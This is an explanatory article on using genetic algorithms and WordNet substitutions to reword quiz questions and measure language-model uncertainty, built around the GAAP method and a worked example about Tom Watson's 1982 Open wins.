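# Genetic algorithms for rewording questions to test language models

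## Testing a language model by rewording its questions

Researchers can test a language model by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates natural selection, can produce the rewordings automatically. It swaps or deletes words in the question, recombines pieces of the resulting versions, and repeats this over several rounds. If a reworded version still asks the same thing and the model gives a different answer, the model is either weak on that question or unsure of it.

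*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) prints ten reworded versions of a question from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The original question is which golfer won the British Open and the US Open in a single year, 1982, as only four players had done before. The answer is Tom Watson. One version replaces "golfer" with "linksman", which means the same thing, so a model that changes its answer from Watson has made an error because of the rewording. Another version uses "driver", which most readers will take to mean someone driving a car, so a model that replied with the name of a racing driver would not obviously be at fault.

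The search starts from the original question and produces variants of it, which the tester puts to the target model. A variant is answer-preserving if it has the same correct answer as the original question. "Linksman" clearly gives an answer-preserving variant, but "driver" may not. If the model's answer changes when the question uses "driver", the change is therefore hard to interpret.

A model may also answer the same question differently by chance, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) switched this randomness off. Song and colleagues left it on and asked the target model each version of a question five times.

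Why not simply ask the original question many times over? Several measures of uncertainty do work that way. The trouble, according to Song and colleagues, is that a confidently wrong model tends to repeat its wrong answer, and the repetition looks like certainty. They support the alternative, changing the input, with a small piece of mathematics. Let a point x₀ stand for the question, a function f for the truth and a function g for the model, where f and g each return a single number. Nobody can compute f. But a tester may know some directions in which f stays flat, just as one can know that "golfer" and "linksman" lead to the same answer without knowing what the answer is. Now move from x₀ a short random distance in those directions, with standard deviation σ, and record how much g varies over the new points x′. For small σ,

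Var[g(x′)] / σ² ≈ ‖∇g(x₀)‖² · sin²θ

Here ∇g(x₀) is the gradient of g, which gives the direction in which g rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and θ is the angle between the gradients of g and f. When the two gradients point the same way, the right-hand side is zero and g stays constant wherever f does. As the angle grows towards 90 degrees, g varies more where f, the truth, stays constant.

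The formula gives zero variance to a model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere, because such a model has the right gradient. In the golf example, a model that answers "Jack Nicklaus" to every variant appears perfectly consistent. The formula also assumes that each x′ lies where f is flat, which is in doubt for the variant with "driver". Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too simple for language models, whose outputs are text, and that drawing exactly equivalent questions is difficult.

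### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a model gets wrong, even though it handled the original correctly. The idea comes mainly from image recognition, where most methods rely on gradients. The attacker computes whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changes all the pixels accordingly at once, by amounts too small for people to notice.

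Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* why making small changes guided by a gradient suits text badly. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "golfer" to "linksman", so there is no gradient with respect to the word itself. Readers can also see every change, however small. A common workaround is to represent words as points in a continuous space, shift the points, and take the nearest real words. Replacing every word this way without regard to grammar produces a malformed sentence.

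Computing gradients also requires access to the model's internals. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a gradient-based synonym attack that needs the target model's architecture and parameters. Someone testing a commercial model over the internet has neither and can only send text and read the model's replies. Researchers call this black-box access, and each call to the target model is a query.

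The information a tester gets back from the model varies, which affects the choice of method. Alzantot and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees the model's prediction and a confidence score. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the target model gives to one particular wrong answer. Companies often withhold such probabilities, so the tester sees only the text of the answer.

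Without gradients, the tester has to search through many possible rewordings by trial and error. A question with five replaceable words and ten substitutes for each has 11⁵ = 161,051 possible versions, including the original.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm samples a small part of such a space and uses the results to decide what to sample next. It keeps a set of candidates, called the population, and renews it in rounds called generations. Each candidate has a score, called its fitness, that determines how likely the algorithm is to pick it as a parent. This step is called selection, and weaker candidates are still picked occasionally.

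The algorithm creates new candidates through crossover and mutation. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another. For example, one parent might start with "Which linksman" and end with "championships", while the other starts with "Which golfer" and ends with "title". Cutting both in the middle and exchanging the ends produces a child with both "linksman" and "title", which neither parent had together. Mutation then makes a random change, which for questions means substituting or deleting a word. Mutation can introduce words that are new to the population, while crossover only recombines those already there.

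Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because it needs no gradients and has a good record on problems with many discrete combinations. They also expected a population of candidates to yield successful examples with fewer altered words. The procedure is general, with nothing specific to language or to making a model fail. The fitness score determines what it searches for, so two researchers who run the same steps with different scores will end up with quite different variants.

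### WordNet

The search needs a source of substitute words, and WordNet is a long-established one. Princeton University built this lexical database of English for use by programs. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense (Miller, *WordNet*, 1995). For example, "golfer", "golf player" and "linksman" form a synset.

Links between synsets record other relations, including hypernymy and hyponymy. WordNet's glossary defines Y as a hypernym of X if X is a kind of Y. X is then a hyponym of Y, so a hypernym is the broader term and a hyponym the narrower one. The *golfer* page of HyperDic, an online dictionary built on WordNet, lists "player" and "participant" as broader terms. Its narrower terms include "medalist", "slicer" (someone whose shots curve to the right) and "driver" (a golfer using the club of that name). This sense of "driver" explains the odd variant about a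 driver, in which the substitution is correct according to WordNet but misleading to nearly all readers.

Replacing a word with a synonym in the right sense should preserve the question's meaning. A hypernym makes the question less specific. The answer to "which player" is still Watson because the two tournaments identify him, but a question with fewer clues might then have several correct answers. A hyponym adds a claim, which may be false. HyperDic also lists "hacker", a person who plays golf poorly, and a question using that word would have no correct answer because no such person won two Opens in 1982.

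About 17 per cent of the words in WordNet had more than one sense when Miller wrote, including ordinary words such as "flight", which had eight. For the noun "leaf", WordNet returns one synset for the part of a plant, one for a sheet of paper and one for the hinged flap of a table, but it cannot identify which sense a given sentence calls for. Miller called this an unmet requirement. A program that takes substitutes from WordNet must choose the sense by some other means or accept words from the wrong one.

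A word's substitution set contains all the replacements that a search allows for it. In the method of Song and colleagues, the set contains the word's synonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms, and the option of deleting the word.

### Similarity scores

A program that produces hundreds of variants also needs a quick way to estimate how far each has moved from the original question. The usual tool is a sentence embedding. A separate language model, generally a small one, turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. Treat two such lists as arrows a and b from a common starting point. The cosine of the angle between them is

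cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Song and colleagues, when they use embeddings of this kind, rescale the cosine to (1 + cos)/2, so that their similarity score runs from 0 to 1. Readers should keep the rescaling in mind, because a score of 0.7 sounds strict and corresponds to a cosine of only 0.4.

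A reworded question can be very close in meaning to the original and still have a different correct answer. Liang and colleagues give an example from school algebra. Solving 24 = 2p for p looks like nearly the same task as solving 24 = 3p, but the first answer is 12 and the second is 8. A question that begins "If doubling the value of p results in 24" shares few words with the first question but is equivalent to it. They therefore require semantic equivalence, meaning that each version must follow from the other. This is stricter than requiring the same answer. "Which player" and "which golfer" are not equivalent, but swapping one for the other in the Watson question doesn't change the answer.

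### Two purposes for the same search

Some researchers, recently including Liang and colleagues, look for a single variant that makes the model fail. Liang and colleagues start from multiple-choice questions that their target models answer correctly, choose a wrong option, and search for an equivalent rewording that makes that option as probable as possible. A language model proposes the rewordings, so the method uses neither WordNet nor crossover, but it still keeps a population of candidates, and the most damaging ones survive into the next round. The resulting counterexample proves that a harmful wording exists but doesn't measure how common such wordings are. Liang and colleagues expect them to be rare for the best models, which is why they need a search.

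Other researchers generate varied rewordings to see how far the answers spread. Faghih and colleagues, who contrast their work with perturbations meant to induce failure, had a language model write several paraphrases of each question, discarded those that failed checks on meaning, and recorded the whole distribution of answers. This distribution distinguishes a model that is right on nine variants out of ten from one that is right on five, although both fail if the goal is to find a single counterexample.

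Song and colleagues generate variants of a question with GAAP, short for genetic algorithm-based adversarial perturbation. The word "adversarial" is misleading because fitness is a variant's similarity to the original question, and the search never uses the target model, which receives the variants only after the set is complete. Song and colleagues say that, unlike users of a standard genetic algorithm, they do not want to push fitness to its extreme. They want a diverse set, so they collect variants from several generations, with the early ones close to the original and the later ones further from it. They then use the target model's answers to compute Inv-Entropy, their measure of the model's uncertainty.

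A tester can therefore put the same GAAP variants to any number of models and compare the results directly. Variants from a search for failures are tailored to the model used in the search, and another model may easily answer them correctly. However, the spread of results over GAAP variants does not estimate how much results would vary with real users' wording. One of the golf variants, for example, contains "triple_crown" with an underscore, which people do not type.

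In a search for failures, a variant that has lost the original meaning can pass for a success. The search will drift towards such variants, because changing the correct answer is an easy way to make a model "wrong". Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *HARDEN*, using the example of a financial question whose rewording alters the fiscal period. This lowers the model's score but also makes the answer key less valid. In a varied set, a bad variant is only one of several, but it inflates the spread. Song and colleagues expect some bad variants and weight variants by how similar they are to one another and how similar their answers are. That should reduce the problem, though it cannot identify which variants are bad.

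### From the 2018 attack to GAAP

Researchers first altered inputs to find models' failures. In 2017 Jia and Liang inserted distracting sentences into reading passages while leaving the correct answers intact. In 2018 Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to attack classifiers of film reviews and of sentence pairs, replacing words with synonyms drawn from word embeddings. PWWS, an attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019, took its synonyms from WordNet. According to *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019), it chose substitutions by the importance of the word and the classifier's confidence. In 2020 Morris and colleagues presented TextAttack, a software framework that describes any attack by its transformation, constraints, goal and search method. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) objected that the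 WordNet attacks pooled the synonyms of all of a word's senses, whichever one the sentence used. Meanwhile, other researchers had started to reword inputs to measure models' uncertainty. In SPUQ (2024), Gao and colleagues varied both the prompt and the randomness of the model's sampling and measured how much the outputs changed. GAAP, which uses genetic search to measure uncertainty, was presented by Song and colleagues in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, where SECA also appeared. In HARDEN, from September 2026, Kumaran and colleagues returned to evolutionary search for failures, using a language model to rewrite whole test cases instead of swapping single words.

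## Choosing the words to change and their WordNet substitutes

GAAP changes only a few words of each question. Song and colleagues pick out key words first and leave the rest alone, so that a limited number of variants can cover more differences in meaning. For a question of p words, the number of key words is

q = int[r · p]

where r is a fraction that the tester sets and int drops everything after the decimal point. The golf question has 23 words, so r = 0.15 gives 3.45 and q is 3. Short questions can be a problem. "What is the capital of France?" has six words, and with the same r it has no key words at all.

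The key words come from KeyBERT, a free keyword-extraction program named after BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. KeyBERT lists candidate words and computes one embedding for the whole text and one for each candidate. It then ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the text's, and returns the highest-ranked ones.

KeyBERT's ranking favors words that fit the question's topic, which are not always the words that determine the answer. In the golf question, "golfer" is close to the topic and "1982" probably scores lower, yet the year and the two tournaments are enough to identify Watson. Some attacks instead rank words by their effect on the target model. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes one such ranking, which deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's score changes. That requires a query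 for every word, whereas KeyBERT never calls the target model.

In the ten variants that Song and colleagues print, only "golfer", "get" and "championships" change from the original question. The words "fifth" and "1982" and the tournament names stay the same in all ten. However, Song and colleagues describe no rule against changing them, so a different ranking could have made "Open" a key word.

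Some questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, have no words worth changing. For example, the meaning of "Which of the following statements is true?" depends entirely on the options. Song and colleagues removed such questions, along with those that were purely mathematical or ambiguously worded, so their MMLU results cover only questions suited to this kind of test.

### Building the substitution sets

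In symbols, the substitution set of a key word t is

SUB(t) = hypernyms(t) ∪ hyponyms(t) ∪ synonyms(t) ∪ {∅}

where ∅ stands for deleting the word. The first population contains every variant that makes exactly one of these changes to the original question. Suppose there are three key words, with 12, 7 and 20 substitutes. Each can also be deleted, so the first population has 13 + 8 + 21 = 42 variants.

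Allowing changes to several words at once gives 14 × 9 × 22 = 2,772 versions, including the original question, which the algorithm explores in later generations. Half of the 42 starting variants change the third word, because WordNet lists more substitutes for it than for the other two.

The same imbalance occurs within a single word's set. The entry *LINKSMAN*, from an online dictionary that follows WordNet, gives everything needed to count the substitutes for "golfer". There are two synonyms, two hypernyms and ten hyponyms, counting alternative spellings such as "medalist" and "medallist". Deletion brings the total to 15. When GAAP mutates a variant, it picks a word at random and then draws uniformly from that word's substitution set. For "golfer", the chances are:

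| Type of edit | Options | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 2 | 13% |
| Hypernym | 2 | 13% |
| Hyponym | 10 | 67% |
| Deletion | 1 | 7% |

The printed variants show this pattern, as seven of the ten replace "golfer" and six of those seven use a hyponym. The share of hyponyms would be higher for a general word such as "person", which has hundreds of them in WordNet, and lower for a specific word that has none.

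WordNet also lists 24 forms of eight famous players' names under "golfer", but marks them as instances rather than ordinary hyponyms. A program that ignored this distinction would choose a narrower term 34 times out of 39 and produce questions that begin "Which Nicklaus became". None of the printed variants has this fault.

A tester who wants a better balance can randomly choose the type of edit first and then a word of that type, so that each of the four types has a 25 per cent chance however many words WordNet lists. This would produce fewer hyponyms but would delete "golfer" a quarter of the time instead of one time in 15, so the tester may prefer to give deletion a smaller weight.

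### What each edit does to the correct answer

Let A be the set of correct answers to the original question and A′ the set of correct answers to the variant. A changed reply is clear evidence against the target model only if the variant is answer-preserving, meaning A′ = A. If A′ is larger than A, the new reply may also be correct. If A′ is empty, no reply is correct, so a different name doesn't necessarily show that the model has lost any information.

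A synonym in the right sense describes the same things as the original word, so A′ = A. If the synonym comes from the wrong sense, A′ could have any relation to A. Open English Wordnet, a newer edition of the database, gives three senses of "championship": the status of being a champion, a competition that decides a champion, and the act of supporting something, such as a cause. The synonyms for the last sense are "backing", "backup" and "patronage". A program that takes synonyms from all three senses could replace "championship" with "patronage" in a question about which golfer won the British and US Open championship.

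Replacing a word with a hypernym, a broader term, usually enlarges the set of correct answers. "Which metal is liquid at 20 °C?" has one answer, mercury. Changing "metal" to "element" makes bromine correct too. A model that switches from mercury to bromine is right both times, but its second answer is scored as an error because the answer key lists only mercury.

Replacing a word with a hyponym usually shrinks the set of possible answers. If "metal" becomes "alkali metal", the question "Which alkali metal is liquid at 20 °C?" falsely presupposes that there is one. It has no correct answer, because all the alkali metals are solid at that temperature. When the original question has a single answer, a hyponym that shrinks the set either keeps that answer or leaves none.

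Deletion can remove a restriction that the answer depends on. Deleting "woman" from "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?" leaves a grammatical question but changes the answer from Marie Curie, who won in 1903, to one of the men who won in 1901. Other deletions are harmless. "The US Open" means the same as "the US Open championship", so deleting "championships" from the golf question doesn't change its meaning.

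The effect of substituting a hypernym or hyponym depends on where in the sentence the word stands. One word lexically entails another if the second applies to everything the first applies to, so "golfer" lexically entails "player". "Watson beat a golfer" therefore implies "Watson beat a player". Adding "never" reverses the implication. "Watson never beat a player" implies "Watson never beat a golfer", but not the other way around. Linguists call the position of "golfer" upward-entailing in the sentence without "never" and downward-entailing in the sentence with it. "No", "never", "without" and "every" all create downward-entailing positions.

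In such a position, broadening a term has the effect that narrowing it has elsewhere, and vice versa. The answer to "Which continent has no snakes?" is Antarctica. If "snakes" is replaced with the broader term "animals", no continent qualifies. Antarctica is still correct with the narrower term "cobras", but Europe and South America are correct too.

Replacing a word with a broader or narrower term can change the answer to a question that ranks or counts things. The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter, but the largest celestial body is the Sun and the largest rocky planet is Earth. A broader term can rule out the original answer as easily as a narrower one, because it adds candidates that may rank higher. In "how many" questions, adding or removing members of the set changes the count.

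The golf question contains a ranking of this kind, "only the fifth in history". The four golfers before Watson were Bobby Jones, Gene Sarazen, Ben Hogan and Lee Trevino. WordNet offers "professional golfer" as a substitute for "golfer". Watson was a professional, but Jones was an amateur, so the new question is wrong because Watson was the fourth professional to do it.

A model would probably still answer Watson, because the question has more clues than it needs. "Fifth" and "1982" each single out one winner, so the question could lose either one without changing the answer. If it lost both, at least five golfers would be correct answers. A genetic search accumulates edits over its generations, so whether an edit is safe can depend on the edits before it.

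### The golf question, word by word

The table traces the substitutes in the ten printed variants to their WordNet entries. The relations for "championships" come from *en championship (n, state)*, a page in ConceptNet, a public database that includes WordNet's links.

| Substitute | Variants | Source in WordNet | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| linksman | 1 | synonym of "golfer" | same answer |
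| driver | 4 | hyponym of "golfer": one who hits the ball with a driver | same answer in this sense, none in the usual one |
| medalist | 2 | hyponym of "golfer": winner of a tournament at medal play | same answer, though the word suggests the Olympics |
| win | 7 | hyponym of "get" | same answer |
| title | 1 | synonym of "championship" | same answer |
| high_status | 1 | hypernym of "championship" | hard to understand |
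| triple_crown | 2 | hyponym of "championship", from baseball and horse racing | false presupposition |
| (deleted) | 4 | deletion of "championships" | same answer |

One sense of "driver" in WordNet is a golfer who hits the ball with a driver. Every player in a major tournament does this, so the narrower term excludes nobody, and Watson is still the correct answer. But Open English Wordnet lists this sense third of five, after the operator of a motor vehicle and someone who drives animals. In the usual sense, the question has no correct answer, since no racing driver won the two Opens.

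Replacing "golfer" with its hyponym "medalist" adds a claim, but the rest of the question already guarantees it. Medal play is golf scored by the total number of strokes, and both Opens use it, so anyone who has won them is a medalist by definition. This is luck, because the program checks only that WordNet lists "medalist" under "golfer" and has no information about how the Opens are scored.

The search changed "get" to "win" through a sense of "win" that doesn't quite fit, though the result is better English than the original. The WordNet listing *Synonyms/Hypernyms (Ordered by Estimated Frequency) of noun won* gives "get" as the broader term for "win" in the sense of gaining something by effort, such as an understanding of finance. It gives no broader term for "win" in the sense of coming first in a contest.

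All the replacements for "championships" come from the sense of being a champion, which has a very broad hypernym. ConceptNet's *high status* covers stardom, seniority and eminence, so a reader of "the British and US Open high_status" has to guess which the question means. The competition sense would have given the much clearer hypernym "contest". Even "title" isn't perfect, since WordNet stores nouns in the singular and the question needs "titles".

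"Triple_crown" is the most damaging substitute. Neither Open awards a triple crown, but golfers use the term for winning the US, British and Canadian Opens in the same year, which Trevino did in 1971 and Watson never did. A model that knows this could therefore favour Trevino.

Four of the ten variants clearly keep the original question's answer. A fifth, with "medalist" and "title", keeps it for anyone who knows the golfing term. Whether the other five do, with "driver", "high_status" or "triple_crown", depends on how charitably one reads them. A golf fan would answer "Tom Watson" to all ten, because they all keep the tournaments, the year and "fifth". A literal reader would object to "driver", because no driver has ever won the US Open.

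The target model can't easily make that objection, because Song and colleagues add an instruction to each TriviaQA question to "answer concisely and return only the name". A model that gives Watson's name for the "driver" variants has ignored a wrong word, while one that gives a racing driver's name has answered the question as worded. The second model appears more uncertain, but the two may differ in how they treat faulty questions rather than in what they know about golf. Even "linksman" is a slightly ambiguous test, because a model that knows all about Watson might still fail if it doesn't know this very rare word.

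### Filtering WordNet's suggestions

One remedy is to identify which sense of a word the question uses and take substitutes only from that synset. A program can do this by comparing the question's embedding with the embedding of each of the word's WordNet definitions and keeping the closest. For "championships", this should easily remove "patronage". Choosing between the status and competition senses would be harder, because both fit the question.

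Sense disambiguation would not have prevented the substitution of "driver" for "golfer", because "golfer" has only one sense in WordNet. The error arises because "driver" has several senses and readers pick one that wasn't intended. A second check has to examine the substitute itself, for example by accepting it only if the intended sense is its most common. This check would accept "linksman" and reject "driver".

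The check would also discard some good words. Substitution data from the University of Hamburg list "championship" and "crown" under one sense of "title", and "label", "name" and "heading" under another. A strict rule might reject "title" because the second sense is common, even though "the US Open title" is clear. Judging the substitute inside the finished question would be better, but it would take more computation.

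A part-of-speech filter stops a program from replacing a noun with a synonym of the verb spelled the same way. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "use", for which WordNet offers "exploitation" as a noun and "practice" as a verb. Its filter keeps the synonyms that belong to the word's most frequent part of speech. This takes little computation but can fail when a sentence uses the word as a less frequent part of speech. Yoo and colleagues have a better rule, which requires the substitute to have the same part of speech as the word it replaces. Neither filter would catch "driver" or "triple_crown", because both are nouns that replace nouns.

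Wang and colleagues also exclude hypernyms and hyponyms because these can produce unnatural replacements, such as "rank" for "fifth". In the golf question, that swap would change "only the fifth in history" to "only the rank in history".

Synonyms alone allow few rewordings. In the senses that fit the golf question or nearly do, "golfer" has two synonyms, "championship" has one ("title"), and "get" has one ("acquire"). These allow 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 rewordings, just enough for the nine variants per question that Song and colleagues use in their experiments. All eleven would draw on the same four substitutes, and a question with fewer synonyms could not supply nine variants. Hypernyms and hyponyms add the variety that Song and colleagues want, but they also produce most of the doubtful variants. A reasonable compromise is to keep them but check them more strictly than synonyms.

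Names need separate protection. "Open" can also mean the outdoors, but a question about the "British and US outdoors championships" no longer names either tournament. Name-recognition software can mark "British", "US Open" and similar phrases before KeyBERT runs, so that they never become key words. Dates, numbers and quoted titles should be protected too, because a small change to any of them can change the answer completely. This rules out a few possible variants, most of which would have been bad.

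### Other sources of substitutes

Many attacks on text classifiers take their substitutes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space based on the words that appear near it in large collections of text. Distance in this space is a poor measure of whether two words are synonyms. For example, "win" and "lose" lie close together because they appear in very similar sentences. A procedure called counter-fitting corrects for this by moving listed synonyms closer together and listed antonyms farther apart.

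The tester then takes the nearest words up to some limit. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* uses at most ten words within a distance of 0.5, limits chosen after experiments on defending classifiers. Higher limits would have included words that are not close synonyms.

Counter-fitted embeddings can supply words that WordNet's editors never linked, but a program can't tell from the distances whether a nearby word is broader, narrower or merely related, as "tennis player" is to "golfer". A merely related word is riskier than a hypernym because it usually excludes the original answer. Wang and colleagues also object that these embeddings give each word a single point whatever its context. All the senses of "driver", for example, share one position.

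Their own alternative gives a word a different embedding in each sentence. They collect up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for every common word, use BERT to compute the word's embedding in each one, and look for the nearest neighbours of the word as it appears in the text under attack. They discard neighbours that turn up too rarely. This finds "encountered" and "saw" for the verb "experienced", and "skilled" and "trained" for the adjective. The method separates the senses well, but its substitutes aren't always grammatical. For example, putting "saw" into their example sentence gives "what I've saw here".

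HowNet is another hand-built database, originally for Chinese and English. It describes each sense of a word by sememes, basic units of meaning such as "human" or "sport", and a program can swap words that have the same sememes. This allows many more swaps than synonyms do, because words with the same sememes can still differ in meaning. For instance, a program may swap two different occupations if they have the same sememes.

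Yoo and colleagues tested searches using HowNet, WordNet and counter-fitted embeddings on the same classifiers. The searches with HowNet fooled the classifiers most often, but that doesn't make HowNet the better source. Yoo and colleagues point out that a looser definition of a valid variant gives a search more candidates and so more chances to succeed. They also checked the three sources differently, using one kind of similarity score for WordNet and another for HowNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

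A language model can also supply the substitutes. BERT-Attack, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, takes its candidates from a masked language model, which has learned to fill in missing words. Given "Which ___ became only the fifth in history" and the rest of the golf question, the model would probably suggest "player" or "golfer", though "man", "woman" and "American" are just as grammatical. Its suggestions suit the sentence better than WordNet's and are unlikely to include "triple_crown". But a word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the original. "Win" and "lose", for example, are grammatically interchangeable in most sentences.

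The simplest alternative is to ask a language model to rewrite the whole question. Song and colleagues do this as a comparison with GAAP, asking ChatGPT for nine paraphrases of each sentence. A paraphrase can change the word order and construction as well as the vocabulary, which WordNet substitution cannot, and it tends to read naturally. But the tester no longer has a list of the edits made to the original question. With WordNet, the tester can record each variant's substitutions and their types, then check whether the target model's answers change after synonyms in the right sense, which would be good evidence of a weakness, or only after hyponyms such as "driver".

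## Running the genetic search: selection, crossover and mutation

Once a tester has the key words and their substitution sets, GAAP needs only a similarity score and a source of random numbers. Starting from Pop₀, the population of single-edit variants, the algorithm of Song and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Score every variant in the current population, Popₜ, by its similarity to the original question. Draw a set of parents, Paₜ, giving higher-scoring variants a better chance.
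2. Take two parents at random, cut both after the same number of words and exchange the ends. Doing this repeatedly gives the offspring, Offₜ.
3. Copy each offspring and change one random key word in the copy. This gives the mutants, Muₜ.
4. Pool the three sets to form the next population: Popₜ₊₁ = Paₜ ∪ Offₜ ∪ Muₜ.
5. Go back to step 1, unless t has reached a fixed limit or every variant now scores below a threshold δ.
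6. Sample the final variants from generations 0, τ, 2τ and so on, where τ is a fixed gap.

None of these steps uses the target model, whereas a search for failures, such as the one by Alzantot and colleagues, scores candidates by the model's answers.

Song and colleagues set δ to 0.7 but give no values for the generation limit, τ, the share of key words or the number of parents. The instructions with their code cover the paraphrase experiments but don't explain how to run GAAP, so anyone who wants to use the method has to choose the missing values.

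The number of parents determines how fast the population grows. If m parents pair off once, they produce m offspring and m mutants, so the next population has up to 3m members. Selecting a third of the population as parents keeps its size steady, while selecting half makes it grow by 50 per cent per generation. At that rate, 42 starting variants could become about 2,400 after ten generations.

### Selecting the parents

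GAAP draws a variant xᵢ with probability

P(xᵢ) = a(x₀, xᵢ) / Σⱼ a(x₀, xⱼ)

where x₀ is the original question, a is the similarity score and the sum runs over the whole population. This is roulette-wheel selection, so called because each candidate has a slice of a wheel in proportion to its fitness. Three variants with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 have chances of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. If similarity made no difference, each would have a chance of 0.33, so the selection is weak.

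Song and colleagues cite a fast way to do the draw. Lipowski and Lipowska (2011), in *Roulette-wheel selection via stochastic acceptance*, pick a candidate uniformly at random and keep it with a probability equal to its fitness divided by the highest fitness in the population. If they reject it, they pick again. They prove that this gives each candidate the same chance of selection as the wheel does. In the example, the variant with a score of 0.70 is kept 74 per cent of the time when picked.

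Selection is weak partly because Song and colleagues rescale the cosine. The three scores correspond to cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which would give selection probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 without rescaling. However, selection probabilities can't be negative, so a tester who used raw cosines would need another way to handle negative values.

Selection is probably weakest at the start, when every variant is only one edit from the original question and the scores are close. If 42 variants score between 0.80 and 0.98, with an average of 0.90, the best has a 2.6 per cent chance of being picked on each draw and the worst has a 2.1 per cent chance. This is a known weakness of the roulette wheel. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) explains that the advantage of the fitter candidates shrinks as the population's average fitness rises.

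Chance also affects which variants become parents. In about 42 per cent of sets of ten spins of the three-variant wheel, the 0.70 variant comes up at least as often as the 0.95 variant. One remedy is a wheel with several evenly spaced pointers, which picks all the parents in a single spin. This matches each variant's share of the parents to its slice as closely as possible, but the slices are still almost equal.

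*Hitting times of local and global optima in genetic algorithms* (2016) notes that roulette-wheel selection has no setting that makes it stricter. A tester who wants stricter selection therefore has to change the scores or the method. Raising each score to the tenth power would change the chances to 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. The tester could also switch to tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes it as the standard choice in evolutionary computation, with larger tournaments giving stricter selection. With tournaments of two, drawn with replacement, the chances are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the cosine has no effect.

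Stricter selection isn't obviously better for GAAP, because a strict rule would fill the population with a few close synonyms, and the aim is a varied set. In *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, Legg, Hutter and Kumar compare tournaments with fitness uniform selection, which may suit this aim better. It favours candidates with fitness levels that are rare in the population, so in GAAP it would favour whichever similarity levels had few variants.

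### One generation, worked through

The answer to "Which golfer won the Open title in 1982?" is Tom Watson, whether the reader has the British or the US Open in mind. The question has eight words, so r = 0.25 gives two key words, say "golfer" and "title".

To keep the example small, "golfer" has only three substitutes, "linksman", "player" and "driver", plus deletion. WordNet lists "championship", "high_status" and "triple_crown" for "title" in the sense of being a champion, and deletion again makes four options. The first population therefore has eight variants. The similarity scores are invented, and the chances follow from GAAP's formula.

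| Edit to the original question | Similarity score | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|
| golfer → linksman | 0.92 | 13.0% |
| golfer → player | 0.94 | 13.3% |
| golfer → driver | 0.80 | 11.3% |
| golfer deleted | 0.86 | 12.1% |
| title → championship | 0.98 | 13.8% |
| title → high_status | 0.78 | 11.0% |
| title → triple_crown | 0.84 | 11.9% |
| title deleted | 0.96 | 13.6% |

Suppose the wheel picks three parents: the variant with "linksman", the variant with "championship" and the variant without "title". Crossover then pairs "linksman" with "championship". For parents A and B, the formula is

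A′ = (A₁, …, Aₕ, Bₕ₊₁, …, Bₚ)
B′ = (B₁, …, Bₕ, Aₕ₊₁, …, Aₚ)

where Aᵢ is the i-th word of A, p is the number of words in the shorter parent, and h is a random whole number from 1 to p − 1. Both parents have eight words here. With h = 4, the children are "Which linksman won the Open championship in 1982" and "Which golfer won the Open title in 1982". One child has both edits and the other has neither, so crossover has recreated the original question.

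Only a cut after word two, three, four or five separates the two edits. The other three of the seven possible cuts reproduce the parents.

Mutation now changes one key word in a copy of each child. In the child with two edits, it might pick "championship" and draw deletion. In the recreated original, it might pick "golfer" and draw "driver", which brings back a variant that selection had just dropped. The next population has seven members:

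| Variant | Origin | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Which linksman won the Open title in 1982? | parent | 1 |
| Which golfer won the Open championship in 1982? | parent | 1 |
| Which golfer won the Open in 1982? | parent | 1 |
| Which linksman won the Open championship in 1982? | offspring | 2 |
| Which golfer won the Open title in 1982? | offspring | 0 |
| Which linksman won the Open in 1982? | mutant | 2 |
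| Which driver won the Open title in 1982? | mutant | 1 |

### Crossover between parents of unequal length

In the next generation, crossover could pair the recreated original question with the variant that lacks "title":

- A: Which golfer won the Open title in 1982
- B: Which golfer won the Open in 1982

B has seven words, so p = 7 and the formula uses only the first seven words of each parent. If both are cut after word five, A′ takes the first five words from A and "in 1982" from B, which reproduces B. B′ takes the first five words from B and words six and seven from A, which gives "Which golfer won the Open title in", without the year because that is A's eighth word.

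All six possible cuts produce a child without "1982", because the child that gets its ending from the longer parent always stops at that parent's word p. Without the year, any Open champion is a correct answer, so a model that replies "Tiger Woods" has not made a mistake.

Deleting a word near the start can cause errors that are harder to spot. Suppose B is instead "Which won the Open title in 1982", with "golfer" deleted, and the cut comes after the fourth word. One child is "Which won the Open Open title in", which is obviously broken. The other, "Which golfer won the title in 1982", no longer names a tournament, but a tester skimming a list of variants could easily miss this because the sentence is good English.

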